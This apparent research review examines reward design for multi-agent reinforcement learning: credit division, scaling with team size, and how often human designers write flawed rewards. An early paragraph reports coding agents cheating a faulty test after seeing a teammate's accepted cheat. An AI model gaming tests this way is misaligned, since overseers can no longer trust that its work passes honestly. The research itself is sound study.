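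An averaged reward was less effective in Pipeline, a three-agent kitchen where the agents have to pass onions along a chain. Standard MAPPO scored 68% below a simple hand-written routine there. The agents earn no bonus until an onion has travelled the whole chain, so at first they have no bonus to share. The problem of rare success from premise 1 therefore applies to the intermediate rewards too.

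Teams of language models can also pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. 94% of the agents cheated after seeing in the shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Their weights never changed, so the behaviour spread through what they read, whereas in the kitchen it came from the rewards used to train the agents there.

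### A second kitchen and a foraging task

Urgun and Gungor repeated the comparison of reward designs in a second Overcooked kitchen and in Level-Based Foraging. In the foraging game, each agent and each piece of food has a numerical level. Agents collect a piece of food by standing next to it and loading it together, which works only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. Some pieces therefore need several agents. The repaired reward had the highest task return in both tests.

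The hand-written bonuses were less useful in foraging. They made the agents learn faster at first, but the final return was 0.664, compared with 0.704 for the task reward alone. The difference is small, as returns usually range from 0 to 1, where 1 means collecting all the food. It still fits premise 2, since bonuses that speed up early learning can leave a team slightly worse at the task.

The 0.704 result also limits how widely premise 1 applies. These teams did fairly well with the task reward alone, whereas teams in Keddouri and colleagues' version of the game almost never succeeded without shaping. The game's difficulty depends on its settings, such as how many pieces of food need more than one agent, and the two experiments evidently differed a lot in difficulty.

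### How much of premise 3 survives

Under Premise 3, added rewards must divide credit according to how the agents depend on one another. The kitchen experiment is good evidence that this division can greatly affect the return. Both conditions gave bonuses for the same events, but the return rose from 0.4 to 65.6 when the agents shared the bonuses.

The result applies only to learners that keep the agents' rewards separate, since how the bonuses are divided among agents makes no difference to a learner trained on the team's total. A designer worried about the division can therefore train on the total instead, but this adds noise in larger teams.

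The successful division also required little analysis of the kitchen. A designer could share every bonus without knowing that one agent supplies and the other cooks. Difference rewards would also have credited both agents for a valid soup, since neither could have made it alone. The acting-only rule failed because it gave almost no reward to an agent whose work was essential, and the experiment provides little evidence that a designer must do more than avoid that.

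Equal sharing also has problems when one agent can do the whole job. Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside a program that imitated human players. In most of their kitchens, agents that started with a competent partner left it to earn the reward for both and never learned to play well. Forced Coordination was the exception, because neither player can make a soup alone there. A reward that works when every agent is needed may therefore be a poor choice when some are not, and a designer would have to know which case applies.

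The experiment also had only two agents, so there were very few ways to divide the credit. Urgun and Gungor ran only one reward search for each condition, and another search with the same method might have found a better or worse reward. Their diagnostic module required people to decide in advance which actions and kinds of credit to measure. Checking whether the supplier gets a bonus is a fairly obvious choice in a two-agent kitchen, but with ten agents and several recipes, a designer might not know which missing bonuses to look for.

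## How the number of dependencies grows with the size of the team

Two agents in a kitchen form only one pair. According to premise 4, the dependencies a designer must consider multiply as more agents join. If each of n agents chooses among five actions, there are 5ⁿ joint actions, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The last column counts every group, including single agents.

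| Agents | Joint actions | Pairs | Triples | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |

Going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies the number of pairs by 190 and the number of joint actions by almost four trillion. How much this matters to a designer depends on which of these columns, if any, the reward function has to account for.

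### Rewards for pairs and triples

A pair term is a reward or penalty that depends on what two agents do together. In the warehouse, a designer might subtract 0.5 whenever robots A and B enter the same doorway at the same time. A separate penalty for each robot can't replace this term, because entering is harmless when the other robot stays out.

A crate that takes three robots to lift and is worth 12 needs a reward term for all three robots together. If the designer uses only pairs and gives 4 for every two robots that lift together, three lifters form three pairs and correctly earn 12, but two lifters earn 4 for a crate that hasn't moved.

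No other set of pair rewards works either, as *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves for games of this kind. Take the reward when all three robots lift, subtract the rewards for the three cases in which exactly two lift, add those for the three cases in which only one lifts, and subtract the reward when none does. The result is 12 for the crate, but it would be 0 for any sum of single and pair terms because all the terms cancel.

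So an exact reward sometimes needs terms for triples of robots, but a shaping reward doesn't have to be exact. Giving 4 points for two robots at the crate might help by keeping them there until a third arrives.

### Short rewards for large teams

A large joint space doesn't imply a long reward function. Suppose a team of robots has to cover a set of targets. The designer can write

R = −Σ (distance from each target to its nearest robot)

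This reward takes one line to write, whether the team has 2 robots or 200. Every robot still depends on the others, because approaching a target is useful only if no other robot is closer, but the designer doesn't have to list those dependencies.

In *PIC*, Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) trained teams of 3 to 200 agents on a navigation task. They used the same reward rule for every team size, a shared reward for getting close to landmarks. Each agent could push itself in four directions or do nothing. Even if each agent picked only one of these five options at a time, 200 agents would have about 10¹⁴⁰ joint actions.

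A short reward can still be hard to predict. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s^3*, gave each member of a team of small language models a private number from 1 to 99. The agents could message one another, and the team succeeded if at least one of them submitted all the numbers in order. The team reward was

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's text allowance used)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a second version, each agent received a reward only if its own list was correct, with the same deduction for text. The two rules are about equally long, but teams of four succeeded 93.2% of the time with the first and 12.5% with the second. Under the second rule, sending a number helps only the other agents, and many agents learned never to send theirs.

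Choosing between the same two rules made almost no difference in a maze where any agent could find the exit alone. Success was 89.6% with the team reward and 90.6% with individual rewards. A designer would have to understand how the agents depend on one another in each task to foresee both results, which can't be done from the reward formulas alone.

Debugging is another difficulty. Jha and colleagues traced the agents' silence by analysing logs from about 155,000 teams and 1.07 million messages, across three training methods. Late in training with individual rewards, 74% of failed teams included an agent that had never sent a message. The agents' written reasoning would have misled a designer who relied on it. At one late checkpoint, the silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%.

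Premise 4 is therefore weak as a claim about the length of the reward. It is more plausible as a claim about prediction and debugging, since a designer who wants to know why a team of 20 fails may have to examine 190 pairs of agents.

### When agents affect only their neighbours

Many of the possible dependencies don't exist in practice. In a coordination graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents if the value of one's action depends on the other's action. The team's value can then be written as a sum of local terms, each involving only linked agents. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives sensor networks, wind farms and mobile networks as cases where such a sum is a good approximation. If each warehouse robot interacts with at most four others, 20 robots have at most 40 interacting pairs instead of 190, and 200 have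 at most 400 instead of 19,900.

Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a chain of 20 agents with five actions each, in which each agent interacts only with its neighbors. The algorithm starts at one end and finds the first agent's best reply to each of the second agent's five actions, which takes 25 operations. It stores the five resulting values, adds them to the payoffs for the second and third agents, and repeats the step along the chain. Finding the exact best joint action this way takes 19 × 25 = 475 operations, while an exhaustive search would have to check 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions.

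The algorithm has to carry those values forward because neighbouring pairs share a member. Suppose robot B can help A with a job worth 5 or C with a job worth 6, but not both. The two pairs' best values add up to 11, but the team can earn only 6. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this inequality and notes that when every pair has a term, each of the n agents belongs to n − 1 pairs. A designer who tunes pair bonuses one at a time can easily overlook such conflicts.

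The task must also be one in which agents interact locally. In the number-sorting task, every agent's number matters, so the graph connects every pair of agents. Garrido-Merchán points out that the computation needed to find the best joint action grows exponentially again when the graph is dense. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many problems don't split perfectly into local parts. Effects also spread over time. A robot that blocks a doorway delays its neighbour now and its neighbour's neighbour a minute later.

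Somebody must also know the graph. According to *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), people usually specify it before training, although it could vary with the state. It would have to vary for robots that drive around a warehouse, because their neighbours keep changing.

### Interchangeable agents and specialised roles

Symmetry also keeps reward functions short. If all the robots have the same abilities, the designer can subtract 0.5 for each pair of robots in the same doorway. This rule has one number to tune, whether it covers 1 pair or 190.

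A symmetrical rule can produce a division of labour. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies rewards that first score each task from the agents' efforts and then combine the task scores. In one example, a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest task score. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to spend on four tasks. If all four behave identically, their highest possible reward is 0.25, which they get by each putting a quarter of a unit into every task. If each takes a different task, the reward is 1. Agents trained on this game over nine random seeds reproduced the predicted difference of 0.75.

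The formula rewards specialists without referring to any particular agent. But agents that share one neural network and observe the same things will act alike, so they need a way to tell themselves apart. In a navigation task, Amir and colleagues found that giving agents separate networks no longer had an advantage once agents with a shared network could sense one another well enough.

Built-in differences in ability are harder to handle. One task in *PIC* has small, fast agents and big, slow ones, with a large penalty when a small agent hits a big one. In a team of 30, with 15 of each, this rule covers 225 mixed pairs. With k types of agent, there are up to k(k + 1)/2 kinds of pair, which is 3 for two types and 55 for ten. If all 20 members of a team have different abilities, symmetry no longer reduces the number of cases, and the designer may have to consider all 190 pairs separately.

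Specialised roles can also make an apparently fair rule unfair, as the acting-only bonuses did in the divided Overcooked kitchen.

### Dividing the team into groups

A hierarchy reduces the number of dependencies by treating each group as a unit. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but dividing them into four groups of five leaves 40 pairs within groups and 6 pairs of groups, or 46 in total. The same division reduces the number of triples from 1,140 to 44. Su and colleagues call hierarchy a promising direction for teams of hundreds or thousands of agents, where language models would set high-level objectives and subgroups would coordinate locally.

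Designing a separate reward for each group of robots works when most interactions stay within the groups. If two groups share a doorway and each is rewarded only for its own deliveries, neither group's reward includes the delay it causes the other. The designer then has to add a reward term for the doorway or reward both groups for their total deliveries.

### Experiments that vary the size of the team

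Experiments with a fixed reward rule show that larger teams can do worse for reasons unrelated to how the reward is written. Liu and colleagues compared two critics on the same task with the same reward. The ordinary critic takes the agents' data as an ordered list, so it has to learn that swapping two identical agents changes nothing. Four agents can be listed in 24 orders, and 20 agents in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The other critic's output does not depend on the order. The table gives average rewards over five runs, with values closer to zero being better.

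| Agents | Ordinary critic | Critic that ignores order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −356 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −436,215 |

Rewards can be compared only within a row, because their scale changes with the number of agents and landmarks. The difference for three agents could be chance, but with 15 agents the second critic cut the penalty by more than two thirds. A designer who saw only the ordinary critic's result might have spent weeks rewriting a reward that was good enough. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found that a critic that ignores the order of the agents did better with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents.

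Jha and colleagues trained their number-sorting agents in teams of four and tested them in teams of up to 16 without retraining. Agents with a team reward outperformed those with individual rewards by 84.9 percentage points in teams of six, 54.7 in teams of eight and 17.7 in teams of twelve, and every method struggled in teams of 16. The task gets harder as the team grows. If every agent sends its number to all the others, a team of four needs 12 deliveries and a team of 16 needs 240. If each delivery succeeds 95% of the time, a given agent receives all the other agents' numbers 86% of the time in the smaller team and 46% in the larger.

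The reward didn't need any terms for those deliveries, but the agents' prompt told them to share their numbers and included an example message, so some of the design work had moved from the reward to the prompt. Each condition had only one training run, and none of the agents trained in a larger team, so the results can't show whether the same reward would have worked with 16 agents from the start.

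A shared reward also gets noisier as teams grow, as the parcel example showed. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a shared reward with a difference reward for teams of two and four drones. The difference reward did better, and its advantage was clearer with four drones. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* had reported the same pattern in 1999. Both papers addressed the problem with a formula that applies to any number of agents.

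Other results depend more on the task. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), performance rose with team size up to a point and then fell, in all the environments and with all the learning algorithms tested. In the smallest environment, teams of two earned 66.5% of the best possible reward, and larger teams brought diminishing returns. *Cooperative Informative Sensing for Monitoring Dynamic Indoor Environments via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 1 to 10 robots to track people in the same building. Extra robots soon added little, but the learned policy's performance did not decline significantly at any team size.

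These experiments support a modest version of premise 4. Larger teams are often harder to train, but most of the experiments didn't compare the fixed reward with a better one for large teams, so they can't show that hand-written rewards caused the difficulty. Where researchers did change the reward, as with the drones, the better reward was no harder to extend to more agents.

### Partners that keep learning

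Non-stationarity is a different problem from the number of dependencies, and it can arise with only two agents. *SACHI* (2026) describes the usual concern that simultaneous learning breaks the assumptions behind standard convergence proofs. Simultaneous learning also complicates reward design, because what an agent learns from a reward depends on what its partners currently do.

For example, in the lifting game without a bonus, lifting is the better choice for a robot only if its partner lifts more than 32% of the time. A bonus of 3 for lifting lowers this threshold to 18%. Suppose the designer gives the bonus only to robot A, and both robots start by lifting 20% of the time. A then learns to lift more, while B learns to lift less because its threshold is still 32%.

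If A learns faster, it soon lifts more than 32% of the time. B then has a reason to lift too, and the robots end up moving the table. If B learns faster, it is lifting less than 18% of the time before A reaches 32%, and A also goes back to waiting. The same reward can therefore succeed or fail depending on which robot learns faster. A designer who had tested the bonus with a partner whose lifting rate stayed at 20% would have seen only the good result.

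Su and colleagues similarly warn that a reward may produce cooperation at iteration 1,000 and defection at iteration 2,000. The growing silence in the number-sorting task probably has a simpler cause, although it looks like an example of this. In the first 50 updates, silent agents were already more likely than the others to answer correctly, so the individual reward favoured silence before the partners had changed much.

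Each added agent is another partner whose behaviour can change, so the effect of a reward is harder to predict. Shared rewards reduce the problem because agents that benefit from the same outcome have no reason to work against one another, but they can still learn to wait instead of acting. Testing a reward with partners at several stages of training would catch some failures, but it would require more training runs.

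### The untested prediction about effort

None of these experiments measured how long people spent designing rewards. The scalability experiment that Su and colleagues propose, with up to 50 agents, would do so. It has three tasks: navigation, collecting resources that agents may have to share or compete for, and keeping a precise formation. For each team size, it would compare four kinds of reward:

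- one that a language model writes from a fixed description
- one that a language model writes from a description that includes the number of agents
- a hand-written reward that people retune for every team size
- a hand-written reward with a fixed structure and no retuning

Su and colleagues predict that rewards written from a fixed description will take the same effort however large the team is. They expect the effort for hand-written rewards to grow at least in proportion to team size, because designers would need explicit terms for dividing credit. They expect training to scale about equally well with every kind of reward, and they accept that the advantage of language models may not be real if all four kinds get worse at the same rate.

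The prediction seems doubtful for navigation, where the one-line distance reward works for any team size and a shared reward needs no terms to assign credit. Formation control may need a target position for every robot, but a short loop can set them all. Lines of code would therefore be a poor measure of effort. Two lines can apply a penalty to all 190 pairs in a team of 20, but the designer has one number to tune if every pair has the same penalty and 190 if each has its own.

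Comparing the two hand-written rewards would reveal the most about premise 4. If the untuned reward did as well as the retuned one at 50 agents, the extra agents would have created no extra design work. If it did worse, the hours spent on retuning would show how quickly the work grows. Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024) write in *GOV-REK* that reward engineering effort is wasted when a system's dynamics change drastically, and this comparison would test whether adding agents is such a change.

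The proposal doesn't specify agents with different abilities for any of the three tasks. Teams of interchangeable agents are the easiest case for a short hand-written reward, so even if the experiment shows that effort hardly grows with team size, the result may not apply to a team of 20 specialists.

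## How much trial and error reward design takes and how often experts get it wrong

According to premise 5, finding a reward that works takes laborious trial and error, and the result carries over badly to a changed task. Trial and error is the usual method. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars. For eight of those papers, the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum of terms and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove well enough.

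Each attempt requires training an agent, so the time it takes depends on how fast the environment runs. In the small gridworld that Booth and colleagues used, training a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes. Commercial video games are much slower. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who create computer-controlled characters, six of them at industrial research labs that used machine learning. One engineer's agent could at first collect only five samples a second and needed millions, so a single experiment took a couple of weeks. A designer said each attempt took days and the team could run only one at a time, which limited how many ideas they could try. The engineers then spread training over many machines, which caused new reliability problems.

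### Thirty designers and one small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course on it: 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. In a one-hour session, each participant trained agents for a game called Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings.

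In the game, food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then return to the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The reward function has just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the sparse reward that matches the task metric and one written by a participant, P25.

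| Agent's condition | Sparse reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

To check the final rewards, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each one directly, using the participant's own discount factor, and compared its score on the task metric with that of the best policy for the sparse reward. A reward that failed this check would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had a reward that passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner layout, 4 of the 12 participants with a 6 × 6 grid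 passed, compared with 10 of the 18 with a 4 × 4 grid. Booth and colleagues had switched to the smaller grid after seeing the first participants struggle.

The reward was supposed to work in every layout, and the game moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent. If all placements were equally likely, someone who trained four agents had about an 80% chance of getting food and water in opposite corners at least once. So most participants had probably seen this hard case and still missed the flaw.

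### Rating each state on its own

Most participants (83%) ranked the agent's possible conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. This was the main cause of invalid rewards, because the agent maximises its total reward over time, and the policy with the highest total may not be the one the participant wanted. P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The best policy under P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking is sensible given that the agent can't eat while it is thirsty.

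The arithmetic is easiest to see when food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that stays at the water is usually hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. Even if it is thirsty one step in ten and loses 1 each time, it still averages 0.17. An agent that sets out for the food has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it does arrive in time, it earns roughly:

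- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food
- 10 × 1 = 10 while eating, until it becomes thirsty
- 9 × −1 = −9 on the way back to the water

The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so even a lucky trip is worse than staying put. An agent that never leaves the water scores 0 on the task metric.

Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's chosen reward function still gave 0.5 for that condition, and it was invalid in the opposite-corner layout.

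### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A designer who judges rewards by training agents may also end up with a reward that works only with one algorithm or one choice of settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. They tested for it with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, built from nine possible values for each of the four numbers, leaving out those that obviously favoured drinking all day. For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps on which the agents weren't hungry. They then changed either the discount factor γ or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again.

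They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the reward pairs in the same order, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Settings compared | Kendall's τ | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
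| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

One reward function gave agents 0.1 when they were fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 were fed on about 47 of the 200 steps in an average episode, compared with about 6 for γ = 0.99.

The discount factor is a slightly unfair test because changing it also changes the agent's objective. With γ = 0.5, a reward nine steps away is discounted to 0.2% of its value, so walking to distant food may no longer be worthwhile. But changing the learning rate doesn't alter which policy is best, and the reward rankings for different learning rates were almost as unrelated. Random variation between runs and the many rewards that nobody would seriously propose will have lowered all the correlations somewhat. But designers care mostly about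 the best rewards, and these changed too. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one setting did significantly better there than a reward from the top three for another setting.

Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 107 rewards that participants had written, using Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. The algorithms' rankings of the rewards were again mostly unrelated. PPO and A2C, two policy-gradient algorithms, agreed more than the other pairs (τ = 0.25). For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, with no shaping.

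Overfitting also seemed common among the participants. Booth and colleagues found it in 15 (68%) of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. P20, for example, had tried a reward with which one standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted another with which the same algorithm kept it fed for 0.2.

The 68% figure is less solid than the validity results. Participants counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected beat their final choice by an average of four steps per episode with any one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues did not rerun each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the final reward may have suited only that algorithm, or it may have been worse in general. Still, the result shows that people who try several rewards often discard one that would have worked better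 for someone using a different algorithm or settings.

This is a problem for research on teams because papers often compare several multi-agent algorithms on one hand-written reward. If the designer tuned that reward with one of the algorithms, the comparison favours that algorithm. The same Overcooked bonuses gave contrasting results in two set-ups, which suggests that team rewards can be sensitive to other details too.

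### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined rewards from published papers, most of them from leading conferences and journals. These rewards also had serious flaws, even though a research team may catch mistakes that students with only an hour would make.

For ten of the papers, Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full reward. For nine, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. This is easy to do by accident. If a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 10 for a collision, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip is worth 50 − 10 = 40, and staying parked is worth 0. The penalty is ten times the reward for 100 metres of driving, but the designer has to compare it with the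 reward for the whole trip.

The other two rewards scored staying parked above a drive that was certain to crash, but they still allowed far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving earned less than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do.

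These calculations need some qualification. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes matter less. The totals also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A designer may also deliberately keep the crash penalty small, because a car that crashes constantly at first could learn from a large penalty that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Some of these rewards may have been useful for training, even though they described good driving poorly.

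Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward. Only one of the ten fully reported its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended an episode. Readers of the other nine could not have reproduced the training problem exactly or learned how many earlier versions of the reward function had failed.

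### Checking a reward without training an agent

Designers might make fewer mistakes if they could check a reward before training on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person who knows the task picks the better attempt from each pair of examples. The designer ranks the attempts in each pair by their returns under the proposed reward, and the coefficient is Kendall's τ between the two sets of rankings.

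Suppose a reward function gives a car a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather the car stayed parked. The successful trip, staying parked, the crash and this policy form six pairs. Most people's preferences match the reward's ranking on five pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

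Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 example attempts, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked the better reward 93% of the time. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the attempts.

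The help in this experiment was unusually good because Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the same task metric they used to decide which reward was better. The low score without help is more informative, because it shows that many participants found it hard to judge a reward made of four numbers by reading it, even with only two options.

A second experiment asked people to set the numbers themselves. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners with postgraduate degrees the eight terms of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The participants adjusted the eight weights to match an expert's choices between pairs of example landings. All of them could see the return of each landing under their current weights, and six of them could also see the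 coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards and measured how often they landed on the pad:

| Reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Weights set without the coefficient (5 people) | 20% |
| Weights set with the coefficient (6 people) | 63% |
| The simulator's standard reward | 100% |

The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which, with five people, is consistent with one person's reward working every time and the other four people's rewards never working. Such a small group is weak evidence about practitioners in general, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and those who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload.

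Participants couldn't train an agent between adjustments because that would have taken too long. They might well have done better with the usual trial and error. On the other hand, they were given the eight terms, which designers normally have to choose themselves. Participants without the coefficient changed the weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times. If each of 50 changes required a two-week training run, like the early ones that Jacob and colleagues heard about, doing the runs one at a time would take almost two years.

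### Designers with no training in AI

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well non-experts design rewards. They recruited volunteers from an online platform, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a reward that would produce the same behaviour, and to describe the behaviour as a goal by listing what should be true at the end.

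About 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. Incorrect goals usually included something that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show when each fact stopped being true, 67% of the rewards and 73% of the goals were correct, though only five people took part in that version. In the main study, participants took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they found rewards more demanding.

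The 47% happens to match the share of trained participants who wrote a valid reward for the hardest layout of Hungry Thirsty, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. Rani and colleagues showed people the exact behaviour they wanted, nothing in their tasks happened by chance, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. This ruled out some of the most common ways for a reward to go wrong. Still, the result suggests that non-specialists can learn reward design. It also suggests that the errors in Hungry Thirsty came more from loops and chance events than from the idea of scoring behaviour with numbers.

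### How the work grows with the number of requirements

None of these studies varied the size of the problem much. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) did, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by adding up to three requirements to a task in which a single agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena. The requirements were to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, and they tried every combination of seven sizes per penalty.

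With one requirement, this took 7 training runs, and many of them produced a good policy. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs did, and with three, none of 343 did. Roy and colleagues later showed that the task was possible by training an agent to meet five requirements at once, using a method that adjusts the penalties automatically during training.

They conclude that reward engineering "clearly does not scale", but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The requirements were not equally hard. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, whereas avoiding lava often does, so the drop between one requirement and two partly reflects which requirement came second. People also don't try every combination of penalties. Someone who tuned three penalties one at a time, trying seven sizes for each, would need 21 runs instead of 343. That works if the best size for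 one penalty doesn't depend much on the others. When the penalties interact, the designer has to keep going back to earlier ones, and the number of runs can grow much faster.

Designing a reward can also take more work when it has to cover more situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) timed online workers as they used sliders to set a reward's weights to make a simulated agent follow a given path. In the usual procedure, participants had to find one set of weights that worked in several environments, and a change that fixed the agent's behavior in one could easily break it in another. In the alternative, participants chose separate weights for each environment, and a statistical method combined them into one reward.

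Ratner and colleagues found that people spent 51.4% less time on average when they designed a reward for each environment separately than when they designed one reward for all of them. They tested this on a gridworld with 30 participants and a robot arm with 60. The reward made by combining the separate designs also did better in new environments. In a further experiment with 3, 5, 7 or 9 environments, total design time rose with the number of environments, and the separate procedure was clearly faster only with five. These results support the part of premise 5 about changed tasks, because a reward that has to work in more environments takes people longer to design, and much of the difficulty comes from making one reward fit all of them.

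Programming agents without rewards can also take more work as the number of settings grows. Many of the game developers Jacob and colleagues interviewed wrote their characters' behaviour by hand, without reinforcement learning, and they too found it tedious to tune large sets of numbers. One struggled to extend a system from tens of types of creature to the hundreds that an online game needed. Anyone who claims that manual reward design scales badly should therefore compare it with other ways of programming the same agents, which may also scale badly.

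### What these results imply for teams

No published study has measured how the time people spend designing a reward depends on the number of agents. The timing experiment by Ratner and colleagues comes closest, but it varied the number of environments and had only one agent. Su and colleagues propose measuring design time for each additional agent but haven't done so. They also propose testing how quickly rewards can adapt to changed conditions, and would use a fixed 24-hour delay to represent a human designer. That delay is an assumption and would be the same for any number of agents.

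The single-agent results probably understate how much trial and error reward design takes for teams. Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy for each reward because their gridworld was tiny. For a team with partial observations, that computation is usually infeasible, so a designer has to judge the reward by training agents on it. Training may fail even with a valid reward, as when two robots both learn to wait beside the table. The designer then doesn't know whether to change the reward, the algorithm or neither.

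Results for teams can also vary widely from run to run, as in Urgun and Gungor's kitchen. A designer who trains once on each of two rewards could easily keep the worse one, so a reliable comparison needs several runs of each.

The habit of rating each state on its own is likely to cause more trouble in a team task than in a single-agent one, because the designer may have to think about how the reward is divided among the agents as well as how it adds up over time. In the kitchen example, the agent that supplied the onions went unrewarded.

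Errors can also accumulate when a team needs a separate reward for each role. If a designer has an 83% chance of writing a valid reward for each of five roles, and the chances are independent, all five will be valid only 39% of the time. With a 47% chance for each role, the figure falls to 2%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a designer who understands how rewards add up will probably get all five right, and one who doesn't may repeat the same mistake in each.

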